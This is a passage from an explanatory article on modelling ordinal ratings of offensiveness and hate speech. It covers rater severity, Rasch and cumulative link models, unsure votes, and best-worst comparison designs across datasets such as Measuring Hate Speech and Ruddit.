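Taylor and colleagues then applied the model to 81,199 ratings of how similar two letters look, on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap between the two highest boundaries was 1.46, while the narrowest gap was 0.55, so the labels were far from evenly spaced. The model also predicts that about half of all ratings of "u" and "ù" will be a 7.

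When Taylor and colleagues split the ratings into two halves, the model's estimates agreed better between the halves than ordinary means did over most of the scale. Ordinary means agreed better for pairs that nearly everyone rated 1. Taylor and colleagues call this agreement illusory, because a mean can't fall below 1 and so hides any differences among very dissimilar pairs. That is a fair point, but the model can't reliably recover those differences either, and its estimates for such pairs were very uncertain. Likewise, the mean hides any differences among SeeGULL's many stereotypes with a score of −1, and the model couldn't reliably recover them.

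These results come from panels of about 25 to 31 people, not three. Letter shapes are also easier to agree on than offensiveness. By the model's estimates, differences between pairs account for 55% to 60% of the variance in the letter data, while agreement in the offensiveness datasets is 0.29 or lower. Taylor and colleagues recommend publishing the model's estimates alongside the usual means and releasing the individual ratings.

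### Use in practice

Few researchers use these models. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers on human–computer interaction and found eight analyses with a cumulative link mixed model and two with the simpler version that has no rater or item effects. They counted 566 other tests, including 39 that the papers didn't identify. Some papers switched assumptions halfway, starting with a test that uses only the order of the answers and then using one that subtracts ratings from each other.

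Syiem and Velloso also reanalysed workload ratings from a virtual-reality study of four ways of learning a task. The original analysis found no significant differences in these ratings, but they found differences in physical demand and stress with an ordinal model. However, they compared three conditions with a fourth on nine measures, and we would expect one or two of those 27 comparisons to reach significance by chance. The reanalysis shows that the choice of model can change a conclusion, but not that the new conclusion is right.

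Fitting these models takes more care than computing an average. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026) describes an Austrian survey about sharing health data in which standard software had numerical problems once the model included a combined effect of trust and knowledge. Such problems can arise when a group of answers never includes certain labels. The same can happen with offensiveness data if, for example, no rater in one language chooses "extremely offensive".

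### Ten questions about each comment

The Measuring Hate Speech project at the University of California, Berkeley, combined a severity adjustment with a longer questionnaire. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) asked ten questions about each comment, rather than only whether it was hate speech. The questions ranged from whether the comment's sentiment was negative to whether it called for genocide, and most had five ordered answers.

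They used a Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It compares neighbouring labels instead of cumulative ones:

log(probability of label *k* / probability of label *k* − 1) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τₖ*.

Here, *θ* is the comment's hatefulness, *δ* is the question's difficulty, *α* is the rater's severity and *τₖ* is the difficulty of moving up to label *k*. If *θ* is 1 and the other terms are 0, the odds of choosing the worse of the two labels are about 2.7 to 1. If the rater's *α* is also 1, the odds are even. A rater with a high *α* is therefore less likely to call a comment hateful, which is the opposite of what severity has meant so far.

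Question difficulty ranged from −2.62 for sentiment to 3.11 for genocide. A mildly hostile comment can get a high rating for negative sentiment, but a comment has to be far more hateful to get one for genocide. The questions can therefore distinguish comments at different parts of the scale, which a single question does poorly.

Kennedy and colleagues planned the overlap between raters. They gave each comment to four people, and each person judged 26 comments, six of which came from a small reference set. Some reference comments received more than a thousand ratings. The shared comments linked all the raters into one network, so the model could compare how severely two people rated even if they had no comment in common.

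Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) report in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* that the full dataset has 50,070 comments and 11,143 raters. After they removed raters who were too erratic or too fast, or who failed other checks, 8,472 raters and 39,565 comments remained. Raters agreed weakly on every question, with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5. Kennedy and colleagues argue that this matters less than usual, because the model can adjust when two people disagree consistently.

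The researchers report a reliability of 0.94 for the comments' scores, which is high for four raters but probably overstates how well four new raters would reproduce the scores. Once the model has accounted for the comment, the questions and the person's severity, it treats that person's ten answers about a comment as independent evidence, but someone who misses a joke may get all ten wrong. The researchers also deliberately chose comments from across the whole range, which raises reliability.

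The Rasch model also revealed a problem with the labels. Its estimates of *τₖ* can come out in the wrong order, which means a middle label is never the most likely answer at any level of hatefulness. Kennedy and colleagues merged labels to reduce such problems, leaving two answers instead of five for the questions on violence, genocide, dehumanisation and status. A cumulative link model would not reveal this problem, because its boundaries are always in order.

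### One dimension and one set of boundaries

Both kinds of model assume that a single quantity lies behind the ratings. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) explicitly assumes that each item has one true severity and that every rater's judgement rises with it, though raters may perceive it differently. The disagreement on principle among the three psychiatrists about mental-health advice suggests that this assumption can fail. If one rater objects to slurs and another to blasphemy, neither is simply harsher, and no single severity value can describe their disagreement.

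The hate speech data contain evidence of this. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (2022), the Berkeley team found that raters were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about their own racial group, even after adjusting for how hateful the comments were. A model can include an extra term for this, but only if the data record who the raters are and whom each comment targets. SeeGULL's raters saw words without a group attached, so their ratings can't show such a pattern.

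Language models used as raters have the same problem. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave the hate speech questionnaire to nine models, and all nine labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median human. But their severity varied. Reversing the order of the questions nearly halved one model's odds of choosing the worse of two neighbouring labels. Severity also varied significantly with the group a comment targeted in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group.

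The basic cumulative link model also gives all raters the same boundaries, except that each person's severity moves them all up or down together. It can't capture that some people use the end labels freely while others stay in the middle. *VetScore* (2026), a project on fact-checking AI answers about animal health, estimated separate boundaries for each person who rated how harmful a claim could be. With five labels, each person has four boundaries instead of one severity value, so each has to rate many items. Taylor and colleagues suggest a compromise that needs fewer ratings from each person, where groups of similar raters share boundaries.

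### Unsure votes in the model

An unsure vote doesn't fit into the ordered categories of a cumulative link model, so the simplest treatment is to leave it out. The model then has less information about the word, so the word's estimate has a wider margin of error and moves closer to the average. This is better than coding "unsure" as 0, which would count the vote as evidence that the word is mild. The estimate can still be misleading if the ratings are missing not at random.

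If unsure raters name the labels they are considering, the model can use that information without choosing a number. It adds up the probabilities of those labels. With the same invented boundaries as before, the estimates for two "moderately offensive" ratings and one unsure vote are:

| What the unsure rater is considering | Estimated offensiveness |
|---|---|
| Unknown, so the vote is left out | 1.0 |
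| "Not" or "slightly" offensive | 0.7 |
| "Moderately" or "extremely" offensive | 1.2 |

A researcher can also add a second equation for the chance of an unsure vote, with its own effects for words and raters. This would show which words confuse people and which people often answer "unsure". Linking that chance to offensiveness could correct for the missing ratings, but only by assuming how unsure raters would have voted, which can't be tested with the ratings.

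Kennedy and colleagues gave raters a range of answers, partly to let them express uncertainty. This again makes doubt hard to distinguish from moderate judgements.

### Publishing the count of each label

Researchers who don't want to fit a model can publish how many raters chose each label. For the profile (−1, 2, 4), they would report one vote each for "not", "somewhat" and "extremely" offensive, and none for the other labels or "unsure". Multilingual SeeGULL would need six small numbers for each of its 7,159 attributes.

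From these counts, readers can calculate a median, a mean with any codes they like, or the result of any vote threshold. They can also leave out the unsure votes or calculate worst-case bounds. An earlier dataset of Wikipedia comments similarly gives the fraction of raters who saw a personal attack, which distinguishes a comment that every rater considered an attack from one that 60% did.

Vote counts don't reduce the random error of a small panel, and they can't show how severe each rater is, because they don't record who cast each vote. Releasing each rating with an anonymous rater number would allow both simple counts and a full model. The researcher would have to make sure the number couldn't identify anyone, especially if a country had only a few raters and the data also gave their age and gender.

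### Asking raters to compare items

Another way to deal with severity is to ask raters to compare comments instead of rating them on a scale. For *Ruddit*, a dataset of 6,000 Reddit comments, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) showed people four comments at a time and asked them to pick the most and least offensive, a method called best–worst scaling. Severe and lenient raters both have to pick one of each, so their overall severity has no effect.

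Each answer gives the order of five of the six possible pairs. If A is the most offensive and D the least, then A is worse than B, C and D, and B and C are both worse than D. Only the order of B and C is unknown.

Hada and colleagues placed each comment in eight different sets of four and had six people judge each set, giving 48 judgements per comment. A comment's score is the share of times people chose it as the most offensive minus the share of times they chose it as the least. If people choose a comment as the most offensive 24 times and the least offensive 6 times, it scores 0.375.

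To test reliability, they repeatedly split the answers for each set of four comments into random halves and calculated a score for every comment from each half. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.88 and a rank correlation of 0.86. The full scores use twice as many answers as each half, so their estimated reliability is about 0.94 by the Spearman–Brown formula. But both halves used the same sets of four. If a comment happened to appear mostly beside very offensive ones, it would look mild in both halves, so scores from new sets would probably agree somewhat less.

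Pei and Jurgens' five-point ratings correlated at 0.67 with Ruddit's comparison scores. Given the reliability of the two sets of scores, random error alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.86. The rest of the gap suggests that the two methods, or the two groups of raters, measured somewhat different things.

The high reliability also required many more answers. Ruddit's design needs 12 answers per item, and each answer requires reading four items. The attributes in the multilingual SeeGULL would need about 86,000 answers under this design, instead of 21,477 ratings. Hada and colleagues cite earlier work in which three people per set were enough to score the sentiment of words. Using three people per set here would halve the number of answers.

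Comparisons can't show whether an item is offensive, because raters must pick a most and a least offensive item from every set of four, even when all four are harmless words or all four are slurs. Hada and colleagues found that comments scoring above 0.2 were mostly offensive, but they based that cut-off on their own reading of comments from different parts of the range, not on the raters' comparisons. Reporting how many stereotypes are at least "somewhat offensive" would still require some ratings with labels to show where that category begins on the comparison scale.
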